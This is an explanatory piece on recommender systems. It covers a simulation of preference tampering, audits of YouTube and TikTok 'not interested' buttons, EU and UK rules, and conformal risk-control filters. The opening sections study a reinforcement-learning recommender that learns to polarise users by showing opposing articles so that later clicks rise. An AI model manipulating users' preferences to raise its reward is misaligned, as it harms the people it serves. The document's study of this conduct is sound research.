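The middle phase can increase total clicks even though it loses some at first. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose it also raises their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44 (an invented figure). Each later left-wing article then brings in an extra 0.04 clicks, so eight of them make up for the loss. Showing the right-wing article therefore increases total clicks early in a session of 30 articles but reduces them near the end.

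The simulation shows that a common algorithm can find and use an effect of this kind when one exists. It doesn't show that a real platform does so, since Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into the simulation and simplified it heavily. They also chose a basic form of Q-learning because it is certain to approach the best policy eventually. The neural-network versions that platforms would use lack that guarantee, so a commercial system might not learn to use the effect.

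They compared the trained policy with a simple one that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then keeps to whichever has done best. The simple policy earned similar rewards, and they conclude that the algorithm tampered even though safer policies were almost as good. But the simple policy also polarises its users to some extent and benefits from the result, because its ten random picks include about three articles from the opposing side. A fairer comparison would use a policy that avoids opposing articles as soon as it can recognise the user's side.

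A penalty on harmful items wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the harm comes from the order in which users see the articles. Every article in the simulation could be accurate and within the platform's rules. A penalty on rejections might help somewhat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strongly left-wing user had a 2% chance of pressing "not interested" on a right-wing article, and each press subtracted 10 from the reward. Showing one would then lower the expected reward by 0.5 instead of 0.3. Recovering that loss would take 13 later articles, so the trick would still increase the total reward in a session of 30.

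Chee and colleagues' policy also steers people. When μ is above 6.7, it shows the teenager baking videos only because they change the teenager's taste, so it would meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition if reinforcement learning had produced it. That definition covers both leading someone away from crash diets and making them more partisan. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers regard recommendations that shift users' preferences as manipulation. Their results with μ at zero make the concern more pressing, because there the policy steered users' tastes purely to get more clicks.

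Kasirzadeh and Evans considered several remedies, including modeling the user's preferences at the start and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of actual clicks. The recommender would then get no reward for changing the user. But people's interests also change for other reasons. If a user who had found politics dull became interested in it on their own, the recommender would still treat them as uninterested. Updating the model would fix this, but it would also reward the recommender for changing the user again, unless the platform could tell which changes its own recommendations had caused.

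They also suggest splitting the recommender into parts that represent different interests. The part representing the user would be trained for engagement based only on current tastes, while parts representing content creators or society could plan ahead with reinforcement learning. They didn't build such a system. In the dieting example, a part representing public health could plan a gradual move toward baking, but the part trained for engagement could not plan to change the teenager's taste.

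## Whether platforms' feedback buttons reduce unwanted content

Users can't see which of these methods a platform uses or how much one press of "not interested" counts, but anyone can press the button and record what the platform recommends next. Researchers call a systematic test of this kind an audit. Two audits of YouTube and one of TikTok have tested the feedback buttons, and their results at first appear to conflict. "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations in one YouTube audit and removed 88% of recommendations on a topic from the homepage in the other.

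### Volunteers on YouTube

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest of the three audits between December 2021 and June 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each of 22,722 people to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own feedback signals, such as "dislike". In the fifth, the button did nothing, as a baseline. The sixth group had no added button.

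Mozilla then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If the two were too similar, the pair counted as a bad recommendation. For example, one volunteer rejected a list of scary twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended the same channel's list of scary opening scenes. Research assistants judged about 44,000 of the 163 million pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest.

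The table combines the rates that Tubefilter (2022) reported with the reductions in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations, among pairs the assistants judged | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

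The 39% is a share of video pairs, not of participants, as Tubefilter describes it. It is also much higher than the rate in an ordinary feed, because Mozilla gave the assistants many pairs that its model had flagged as likely to be bad. Mozilla estimated the rate across all pairs in the baseline group at about 2.3%.

Mozilla's data contain an average of about 5,400 later recommendations for each rejected video, so at a rate of 2.3%, a user who sent no signal would get roughly 124 similar ones. If the reductions in the table also hold for ordinary pairs, "don't recommend channel" would cut that to about 70, and "not interested" to about 110. Someone who rejects a video and then sees 110 more like it over the following months will probably conclude that the button doesn't work. One of the 2,758 people who answered Mozilla's survey wrote that "nothing changed."

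Of the four signals, "don't recommend channel" has the clearest intended effect. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that about 0.1% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video in the group that sent this signal, compared with about 0.4% in the baseline group. YouTube still recommended some channels that people had asked it not to, even within a week of the request. A few volunteers may have found the channel again through search and watched it, but Mozilla doubts that this accounts for every case.

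YouTube rejected Mozilla's findings. The Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* quotes YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez as saying that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company added that Mozilla's report didn't account for how YouTube's systems work.

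The first objection is partly right. Mozilla concedes that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress every later video on a subject. One of its examples of a bad recommendation pairs two Fox News clips by the same presenter, one about Justin Trudeau and the other about transgender people. A viewer might have rejected the first because of its subject and been happy to see the second. But a wish to avoid echo chambers doesn't explain why YouTube kept recommending a channel after a user had pressed "don't recommend channel".

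### Simulated viewers on YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same controls in August 2022 with 139 software-operated accounts, which auditors call sock puppets. They assigned each account one of four topics for which earlier researchers had listed YouTube channels: the alt-right, atheist criticism of religion, the American political left and the American political right.

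An account first watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to half an hour each. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2% to 20% for the alt-right and from 11% to 37% for criticism of religion. The account then repeated one action 40 times. If the action was to reject a recommendation and the homepage had none on the topic, the account refreshed the page instead.

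The first two columns of figures in the next table are averages across the four topics. The last two show the average relative change that Liu and colleagues calculated for the homepage and for the list beside a playing video, respectively.

| Repeated action | Topic's share of homepage before | After | Change, homepage | Change, beside a video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only refresh the homepage | 26% | 34% | +32% | −2% |
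| Dislike a recommended video | 30% | 20% | −30% | −17% |
| Watch politically neutral news | 26% | 16% | −38% | −1% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 26.5% | 14.5% | −45% | +24% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 34.5% | 18% | −49% | −2% |
| Delete a video from the watch history | 26.5% | 7% | −77% | −20% |
| "Not interested" | 28.5% | 3.5% | −88% | −9% |

"Not interested" and "don't recommend channel" were the only actions that significantly reduced homepage recommendations on all four topics. Results varied around the 88% average. "Not interested" removed every alt-right recommendation but lowered the share from the political left only from 28% to 10%. The samples were small, with five accounts for each combination of action and topic and ten recommendations per account, so the drop from 28% to 10% was from 14 recommendations to five.

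After accounts used "don't recommend channel", the rejected channels almost disappeared, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. After accounts used "not interested", other channels on the topic filled at most 10%. Someone who blocks one tarantula channel should therefore expect to see others, while rejecting individual tarantula videos may reduce recommendations on the whole subject.

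Deleting videos from the watch history looks nearly as effective, but the accounts had watched only 40 videos and then made 40 deletions, which left YouTube with hardly any history to base recommendations on. A user with years of viewing who deletes a handful of spider videos would probably see a much smaller change.

None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues always measured these while playing a video on the unwanted topic, and they suggest that the current video influences the list more than the user's past feedback does. They contrast their result with a 2021 audit by Tomlein and colleagues, in which watching videos that debunked a conspiracy theory reduced conspiracy videos in this list. Tomlein and colleagues measured the list first beside a video promoting the theory and then beside one debunking it, so the change of video could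 explain much of the improvement. Mozilla's volunteers also got slightly less benefit from the controls beside a video than on the homepage.

### Finding and using the buttons

Feedback buttons can only help people who know about them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, excluded those who failed attention checks, and weighted the remaining responses by age and gender to match YouTube's adult users in the United States. The column on use covers only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings come from those in this group who had used the control to deal with such recommendations.

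| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Effectiveness rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

So 44% had never heard of the button that worked best in the simulation, while nearly everybody knew the one people found least useful. Users ranked "don't recommend channel" first and deletion second, the same order as in Mozilla's experiment. They may have been judging by what they could see, since it is easier to notice that a channel has vanished than that a subject has become less common.

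YouTube puts "not interested" and "don't recommend channel" in a menu behind three dots, and people have to find a video on another page to delete it from their history. Mozilla used its sixth group, which had only YouTube's own controls, to test whether a more convenient button would increase feedback. People with the one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. This difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few very active people made it too uncertain. When Mozilla left out everyone who gave feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was clearly significant. The button didn't reduce how much people watched.

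Excluding people based on how often they gave feedback could bias a test of how often people give feedback. But the button probably pushed more people over the limit of 50 than the menus did, so excluding them would tend to understate its effect. A bigger doubt is whether ordinary users would respond like these volunteers, who had installed a tool for complaining about recommendations. Even without the extra button, they gave feedback about once every 27 videos, more than 100 times as often as VK's users press "dislike".

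### Skipping and rejecting on TikTok

TikTok users can find the "Not Interested" button by holding a finger on a video or opening the "Share" menu. Levi Kaplan and four colleagues at Northeastern University tested it for *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They worked out how the app reports viewing to TikTok's servers, which let them copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts. They could then use each new account differently from the same starting point.

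The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its For You feed. It watched those on the topic to the end and skipped the others within two seconds. A language model classified each video as on or off topic from its description, hashtags and uploader's profile. Cooking and betting each grew to 44.5% of the feed, and fitness to 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% and each of the other topics 1.5%.

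The best-known figures from the audit come from a preliminary test on only one topic, cooking. Six copied accounts, two for each behaviour, each went through 200 more videos.

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed | Reduction compared with watching |
|---|---|---|
| Watch them | 30.5% | – |
| Skip them | 16% | 47.5% |
| Mark them "Not Interested" | 4.75% | 84.4% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the rejection outweighed the interest that TikTok normally infers from a full viewing. Rejecting videos immediately might have an even stronger effect.

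The researchers then compared skipping with the button in five runs for each topic. The accounts that used the button saw significantly fewer videos on the topic in three cooking runs, three fitness runs and four betting runs. In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well. Swiping away at once is therefore a reasonable but less reliable substitute for TikTok users who don't know about the button.

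### When accounts start watching again

In the last phase, half of the accounts kept skipping or rejecting their topic for another 200 videos. The others began watching it without giving any negative feedback. The researchers counted a "relapse" when an account that had started watching its topic saw significantly more videos on it than its counterpart that hadn't.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
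|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Press coverage often left out that these accounts had gone back to watching videos on the topic. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reported that the effect of feedback fades unless users keep repeating it. It also wrongly attributed the work to Northwestern University. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* warned that rejected topics may return within minutes once users stop pressing the button, though it mentioned further down that the accounts had resumed watching. The paper's abstract encourages this misunderstanding because it refers only to accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest".

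The audit can't show whether the effect of a rejection wears off by itself, because it included no accounts that stopped pressing the button and then ignored the topic. Mozilla's data suggest that it may not on YouTube. The proportion of bad recommendations that the controls prevented didn't change much between the first week and more than four weeks later, although similar videos became less common in every group, including the baseline.

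A relapse in this sense isn't always a failure. Someone who rejected cooking videos during a diet and later starts watching them again probably wants more. But for someone trying to stop gambling, one evening of watching betting videos shouldn't undo their restraint over 200 videos. Relapses were least common for betting, but TikTok also has far fewer betting videos. An account with no interest in betting saw about three in 200 videos, which gives it few chances to start watching them again.

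Small numbers also make a relapse harder to detect. If the account that kept rejecting betting videos saw two of them in 200 videos, the account that had stopped had to see about 12 for the difference to pass the researchers' test. Even then, the feed hadn't necessarily returned to its original state, because the test compared it with the feed of an account still giving negative feedback.

TikTok had not replied to Northeastern Global News when it published its article.

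### Why the audits disagree

The three audits differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues | *When 'For You' Isn't For You* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | YouTube, 2021–22 | YouTube, 2022 | TikTok, published 2026 |
| Users | Volunteers | Simulated | Simulated |
| Subjects | Whatever people rejected | Four political and religious topics | Cooking, fitness, betting |
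| Rejections | About five per person who rejected anything | Up to 40 in a row | Every video on the topic, out of 200 |
| Measure | Similarity to a rejected video | Topic's share of the homepage | Topic's share of the feed |
| Effect of "not interested" | −11% | −88% | −84% (cooking) |

Changes to YouTube are unlikely to explain the gap between the first two studies, because Liu and colleagues collected their data less than two months after Mozilla finished. The simulated accounts also produced similar reductions on YouTube and TikTok, even though they were tested at different times. This suggests that how the researchers used the buttons matters more than which company made them.

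The number of rejections is probably the biggest difference. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected anything averaged about five rejections each, over as much as seven months. A simulated YouTube account could reject 40 videos on one topic in under six hours, and it had watched almost nothing else. Its rejections therefore made up a large part of the data YouTube had on it. A volunteer's rejections were a smaller share, because YouTube also had data on everything else that person had watched.

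Volunteers also kept using YouTube as usual. They could reject one horror video and watch another the same evening, which would make a third a reasonable recommendation. Simulated users do this only if programmed to, and Google's own simulation of dislikes left out this behaviour too.

People in Mozilla's baseline group, whose "Stop Recommending" button did nothing, could still use YouTube's built-in controls. Any who did would have seen fewer bad recommendations, which would make feedback look less effective in the other groups than it was.

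The results also depend on what each study measured. Liu and colleagues treated all channels on the political right as one topic, and their accounts rejected such channels repeatedly. Mozilla looked for videos similar to one that the user may have rejected only once, and a single rejection gives YouTube much less information.

Where the recommendations appeared can explain only some of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the bad recommendations in Mozilla's data appeared beside a video and the other half on the homepage, and that "not interested" had no effect beside videos. An 88% reduction on the homepage would still have cut the total by 44%, four times the reduction Mozilla found.

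Mozilla's figures are thus the better guide to what occasional use of a button achieves, while the simulations show what persistent use can do. The user who can't stand spiders should expect little from rejecting one tarantula video, but much more from rejecting every spider video on the homepage and not watching any. This is hard for people who find the videos upsetting, because they have to see each one, or at least its thumbnail, before they can reject it. Similarly, Liu and colleagues consider the buttons no substitute for moderation of harmful content.

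### What the law requires of these controls

Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as described is a "dark pattern", a deceptive design that violates the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 25 of the Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But the audit offers only limited support for his argument, because the button usually worked and the unwanted content returned after renewed watching.

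Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering a feed must let users switch between them at any time, from where the feed appears. The article doesn't require a "not interested" button, and it is debatable whether such a button counts as one of the options platforms must explain.

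Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this choice easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop overriding it. In a feed without profiling, watching beetles would no longer lead to recommendations of spiders, but the feed also couldn't learn from the user's behaviour that spiders are unwelcome.

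British rules come closer to requiring a feedback button that works. Codes of practice for protecting children under the Online Safety Act, issued by the communications regulator Ofcom, took effect in July 2025. They recommend that large services whose recommenders pose enough risk to children let children give negative feedback on recommended content, and that the recommender take this feedback into account. A company may choose other measures if they meet its duties under the Act. Ofcom can fine companies that breach those duties up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Neither the EU Act nor the British codes specify how much unwanted recommendations must fall after a user rejects something.

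In a lawsuit, New York accuses TikTok of giving thousands of people, including children, non-working versions of controls they had tried to turn on (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). The accusation covers "Algo Refresh", which resets a user's recommendations. A court unsealed the allegations in October 2026.

Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) adds that the tests allegedly ran throughout 2023 and measured the feature's effect on viewing time and advertising revenue. The complaint quotes a product manager on TikTok's digital well-being team, who objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people transparency and control. TikTok rejects the allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to see how they work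 in the real world.

Mozilla also gave some people a button that did nothing, but they had volunteered for an experiment. If New York's account is accurate, TikTok could have used its own tests to compare what users saw after a real reset with what they saw after a fake one. Outside researchers can make that comparison only with volunteers or simulated accounts.

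## Filtering any recommender's output to a chosen risk level

Someone who presses "not interested" can't know how many similar videos will follow. In the audits, the button reduced unwanted recommendations by between 11% and 88%. De Toni and colleagues propose letting the platform or the user choose the largest acceptable share of unwanted recommendations, such as 2%. A statistical method called conformal risk control then determines how strictly to filter the recommender's output to keep the average share within that limit, without changing the recommender itself.

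### One threshold and one measure of risk

The filter's only setting is a threshold λ. It drops every candidate that scores below λ and shows the user the best k of the rest, where k might be 20. The score can be the ranker's estimate of the item's relevance. A follow-up paper, *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026), instead uses one minus the predicted probability that the user will flag the item, so raising λ first removes the items most likely to be flagged.

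The risk of a list is the share of its items that the user flags:

risk = flagged items in the list / all items in the list

One flagged video in a list of 20 gives a risk of 1/20, or 0.05. For an empty list, the same calculation would divide zero by zero. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) therefore keeps the denominator at one or more, which gives an empty list a risk of zero. The method needs such a convention because at least one threshold has to be safe for everyone.

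Because this measure counts only flags, a platform could meet its target by hiding the button deep in a menu.

### Choosing the threshold

The platform needs a calibration set, a group of users whose flags are recorded but were not used to train the score. For any λ, it can work out the list each of these users would have received and the share of it they flagged. The platform could choose the lowest λ at which the average risk is no more than the target, α, but the risk for the next user may be higher because a threshold can look good on one group of users partly by luck.

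Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add a small safety margin. With n calibration users, their rule picks the lowest λ for which:

n/(n + 1) × average calibration risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

This amounts to adding one imaginary user who flags everything, then requiring the average over all n + 1 users to be at most α. Multiplying by n + 1 gives a simpler form, which Xu, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, use:

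sum of the calibration users' risks ≤ (n + 1)α − 1

The table applies the rule with α at 0.02.

| Calibration users | Largest allowed sum of risks | Largest allowed average |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | −0.02 | None |
| 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.0101 |
| 999 | 19 | 0.0190 |
| 9,999 | 199 | 0.0199 |

With 999 users and lists of 20 videos, a sum of 19 allows 380 flagged videos out of 19,980. With fewer than 49 users, no threshold qualifies even if nobody flagged anything, because the imaginary user alone pushes the average above 2%. The rule then defaults to the strictest threshold, which here shows nothing to anybody.

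A target of 2% would be far too loose for Kuaishou, where most of the people who flag anything reject fewer than one video in 1,000. Suppose that users flag 0.2% of the videos in unfiltered lists and the platform wants to halve that. It needs more calibration users when flags are this rare. With α at 0.001 and 999 calibration users, the allowed sum is zero, so a single flagged video rules out a threshold. With 9,999 users, the allowed sum is 9, or 180 flagged videos among about 200,000.

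### Why the rule works

The guarantee assumes that the calibration users and the new user are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. This is true, for example, if the platform draws them all at random from the same population.

The theorem also assumes that each user's risk lies between 0 and 1, never rises as λ rises, and is at most α at the strictest threshold. (A further technical condition concerns the risk's value at the exact points where it jumps.) The proof compares the chosen threshold with an ideal one that nobody can calculate in practice:

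1. Suppose the new user's reactions were already known. The ideal threshold is the lowest at which the average risk of all n + 1 users is at most α.
2. The chosen threshold is at least as strict as the ideal one, because the rule counts the new user's risk as 1 and the real risk can't be higher.
3. Risk never rises as the filter becomes stricter, so the new user's risk at the chosen threshold is no higher than at the ideal one.
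4. The ideal threshold depends on the n + 1 users as a group, not on which of them is new. Since the new user is equally likely to be any of them, their expected risk at the ideal threshold equals the group's average, which is at most α.

The new user's expected risk at the chosen threshold is therefore at most α. The proof uses no facts about the recommender or the score, so the method works with any recommender. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the filter may have to remove far more items to meet it.

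Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, under some extra conditions, the expected risk is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target α. With n = 999 users and a target of 2%, it would lie between 1.8% and 2%, provided the unfiltered risk was above 2%.

"Expected" here means an average over both the new user and the choice of calibration users, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose true risk is above 2%. Because the limit is on average harm, a few users can also fare much worse than the rest.

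### From search results to flags

The method grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control extends this guarantee to other measures of error, such as the fraction of a tumour that a model fails to mark.

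Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues had already applied a related method to recommenders. Their filter also keeps items that score above a threshold. An item's score is the model's estimate of how often it would be preferable to another candidate. An item counts as a mistake if it isn't truly among the best m, such as the top fifth. They tested it on two collections of search results, from Yahoo and MS MARCO.

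The method for setting the threshold comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats the choice as a series of statistical tests. The filter starts very strict, and the procedure loosens it step by step until the data no longer show convincingly that the risk is below α. The resulting guarantee is stronger than that of conformal risk control because it covers the calibration set actually used, except for a small probability δ that the set was unlucky.

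That promise requires more data. The simplest test in the recommender paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues accepts a threshold only if:

average calibration risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) < α

With δ at 0.1 and α at 0.02, this takes at least 2,879 users even if nobody flags anything, compared with 49 for conformal risk control. Xu and colleagues use a sharper test that reduces the 2,879 to 114.

De Toni and colleagues presented their version at the RecSys conference in Prague in September 2025. They combined the thresholding step from the earlier recommender paper with the calibration rule from conformal risk control, and counted flagged items instead of items outside the best m. To their knowledge, no one had used conformal methods to limit the share of unwanted content in recommendations before. A journal version adds a test on song dislikes from Yandex Music, according to *From reproducible evidence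 to safer and more useful recommendations*, an announcement of newly accepted articles.

Xu and colleagues set a separate risk level for each stage of systems that retrieve candidates and then rank them. The main version of their conformal method guarantees the retrieval level for any number of calibration examples, but it guarantees the ranking level only as that number grows without limit. De Toni and colleagues avoid this complication by controlling risk only for the final list.

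Moving from Learn then Test's statistical tests to conformal risk control reduced the amount of data needed, but conformal risk control requires that the risk never rise as the filter gets stricter. Learn then Test doesn't have this requirement.

### When a stricter filter makes the list worse

De Toni and colleagues argue that their risk meets this condition because removing items can't increase it. Removing items can't increase the number of flagged items, but it can increase their share. Suppose a ranker trained on watch time scores the tarantula clip 0.9, a heron clip 0.7, a beetle clip 0.6 and a baking video 0.4, and the user would flag only the tarantula clip.

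| Threshold | Videos left | Flagged share | Worst share at this or any higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Tarantula, heron, beetle, baking | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Tarantula, heron, beetle | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Tarantula, heron | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Tarantula | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in the threshold removes a video the user would have accepted, until only the tarantula video remains. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the risk might not always fall, but they attribute this to the order in which items appear, which has no effect in this example.

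Using separate scores for filtering and ranking doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the user sees the ranker's top two videos, and its order is heron, beetle, tarantula. If the filter wrongly gives the heron the lowest safety score, a slightly higher threshold removes the heron and the tarantula moves into the top two, so even the number of flagged videos rises from zero to one.

Without the condition, the third step of the proof fails, and so does the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected risk can then come arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the target. This happens because the search may pick a threshold that did well by luck.

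*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows how this happens in an artificial case. Suppose each user sees one video and there are 100 thresholds. At each threshold the user has a 5% chance of flagging the video, independently of the others, and a final threshold shows nothing. With 99 calibration users and a target of 2%, a threshold passes if at most one of them flagged the video. Any given threshold has about a 4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 98%. The true risk is therefore about 4.9%, more than twice the target. With 999 users, a threshold this bad almost never passes, so the problem practically disappears.

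Results on real data may be much better than this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one person is added to or removed from the calibration set. If it changes little, the guarantee nearly holds even when the risk sometimes rises. Angelopoulos tested this on a model that marks tumours in medical images, measuring the share of marked pixels that were wrong, which has the same form as the share of recommended videos that a user flags. With 500 calibration images, the estimated correction to α was only 0.00007.

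That model's scores estimated whether each pixel belonged to a tumour, so higher-scoring pixels were more likely to be right. A recommender's watch-time score has no such connection to flags. Kuaishou users watched about the same share of flagged and unflagged videos, so a flagged video could easily be at the top of the list.

### Counting the worst case, and what it costs

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a repair, which De Toni and colleagues adopt in a footnote. It replaces each user's risk at a threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one, as in the last column of the table. This number cannot rise as the filter gets stricter, so the proof works again. The real risk is never higher than this number, so the guarantee covers it too.

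The repair makes some flags count much more than others. If the filter uses the ranker's own score, it removes videos from the bottom of the list. A list whose only flagged video is in fourth place will at some point shrink to four videos, one of them flagged, so its worst risk is 1/4. In general, a single flagged video in position j counts as 1/j.

With 999 calibration users, the sum of the risks may be at most 19. Under the original measure, 380 users could each have one flagged video among 20. Under the repaired measure, the limit would be 19 users if those videos were all in first place. If the videos were equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions, each would count as 0.18 on average, and the limit would be about 105 users. The platform would therefore need a much stricter threshold, which would remove many videos users would have liked.

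Aldirawi and colleagues measured a similar drawback in a test on detecting objects in photographs, where a cautious system returns more possible objects. The system returned an average of 5.1 objects per image with standard conformal risk control and 12.6 with the worst-case repair. A cautious recommendation filter instead leaves a shorter list.

They propose keeping the original risk and lowering the target instead. With m possible thresholds, they subtract this amount from α:

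√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m)))

In the photograph test, this reduced the average to 8.7 objects. But the correction can be large relative to a small target. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration users, it is 0.056, nearly three times a target of 0.02, so the method can't be used. With 10,000 users, the correction is 0.018, which leaves a target of 0.002. With 100,000, it is 0.006, and the method becomes practical.

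A milder correction is to average the risk across users at each threshold, then take the highest average over all stricter thresholds. This reduces the effect of one user having a high risk by chance at one threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works as the calibration set grows without limit, but their proof does not cover sets of a fixed size. The correction based on stability is milder still, but in practice it relies on an estimate from resampled data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof for that estimate to future work.

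The platform could also redefine risk as the number of flagged videos divided by the 20 available places, instead of by the number shown. As long as the filter and the ranker use the same score, a stricter threshold could then never raise the risk, and De Toni and colleagues' original argument would hold. However, a list consisting of one unwanted video would have a risk of only 0.05.

### What the platform has to supply

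The filter needs the candidates' scores, a record of flags and a calibration set. The platform can calculate the threshold once for each value of α, store it, and update it from time to time as new data arrive. For each request, the filter only has to remove candidates by comparing their scores with the threshold, then pass the rest to the ranker. According to De Toni and colleagues' follow-up paper, recalculating a threshold takes far fewer of a platform's resources than retraining.

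The filter avoids retraining the main recommender, but it still needs a score from a trained model. In their 2025 experiments, De Toni and colleagues trained four recommenders, including SiReN and SIGformer, to supply this score. A platform can reuse its existing ranker, but to filter by the predicted chance of a flag, it has to train a model on past flags, which are rare and therefore hard to learn from.

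De Toni and colleagues describe the calibration set as a collection of user-item pairs, but they average the risk over users' lists, so the set's size, n, should be the number of lists. If a platform with 999 users and 20 videos each entered 19,980 pairs as n, the safety margin would be 20 times too small. A platform also needs to know how people would react to videos that move up when the filter removes others, which ordinary logs don't record.

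One user's flag barely changes the threshold. If the user who can't stand spiders is in the calibration set and flags one more of 20 videos, the sum of the risks rises by 0.05, against a limit of 19. Any resulting change in the threshold applies to everybody and isn't specific to spider videos. The user will see fewer spider videos only if the scoring model also learns from the flag or receives it as an input.

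### When the filter has to remove everything

De Toni and colleagues prove that for any target risk, there are cases where a filter can meet the target only by removing every item. In their example, the target is 0.1, and the ranker gives item D a score of 5 and items A, B and C a score of 1 each. The argument works if D is the item the user would flag. The full list then has a risk of 1/4. Any threshold above 1 and up to 5 leaves only D, with a risk of 1, and any threshold above 5 leaves nothing. The example also contradicts the paper's earlier claim that removing items can't increase the risk.

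This result is about a single list, but the guarantee covers an average over users. If most other users' lists contain nothing they would flag, the filter can leave this user's list unchanged and still meet the target, so this user keeps seeing D.

How much the filter can lower the average share of unwanted videos depends on how well the score separates flagged videos from the rest. Suppose 0.2% of videos are flagged whatever their score. Raising the threshold then shortens the lists, but on average 0.2% of the remaining videos are still unwanted. The average falls only when some lists become empty and count as zero, so the platform would have to show nothing to half of its users to halve the risk. If flagged videos always scored lowest, the filter could remove them and leave everything else.

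A filter that uses the ranker's own score also can't replace the videos it removes from the list. The list shows the 20 highest-scoring videos, so a threshold below the twentieth video's score removes only candidates the user would never have seen. A higher threshold removes videos from the list, but it also removes every lower-scoring candidate, so the places stay empty. If the filter uses a separate score, lower-ranked videos can move up. With 120 candidates from retrieval, it can remove 100 and still fill a list of 20.

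Even then, a strict target or a weak score can leave too few candidates to fill the list. De Toni and colleagues fill the empty places with videos the user has already watched and didn't flag.

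## Replacing filtered items with ones the user has already watched

De Toni and colleagues accept an old video as a replacement only if the user watched more than a fraction τ of it and did not flag it. For example, if the filter removes a tarantula clip, the platform could replace it with an otter video that the user watched to the end last week.

People return to things they have enjoyed. *RepeatNet*, a paper on predicting such returns, cites research that found this habit in many areas, from visits to the same business to repeat viewings of a video. De Toni and colleagues report that Kuaishou users spent longer on a video the second time, on average, but this doesn't show that people want to rewatch a video they have already finished. Among repeats that users never flagged, at least three quarters of the first viewings lasted 1.4 seconds or less, so Kuaishou was mostly repeating videos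 that people had barely seen.

### What makes a repeat safe

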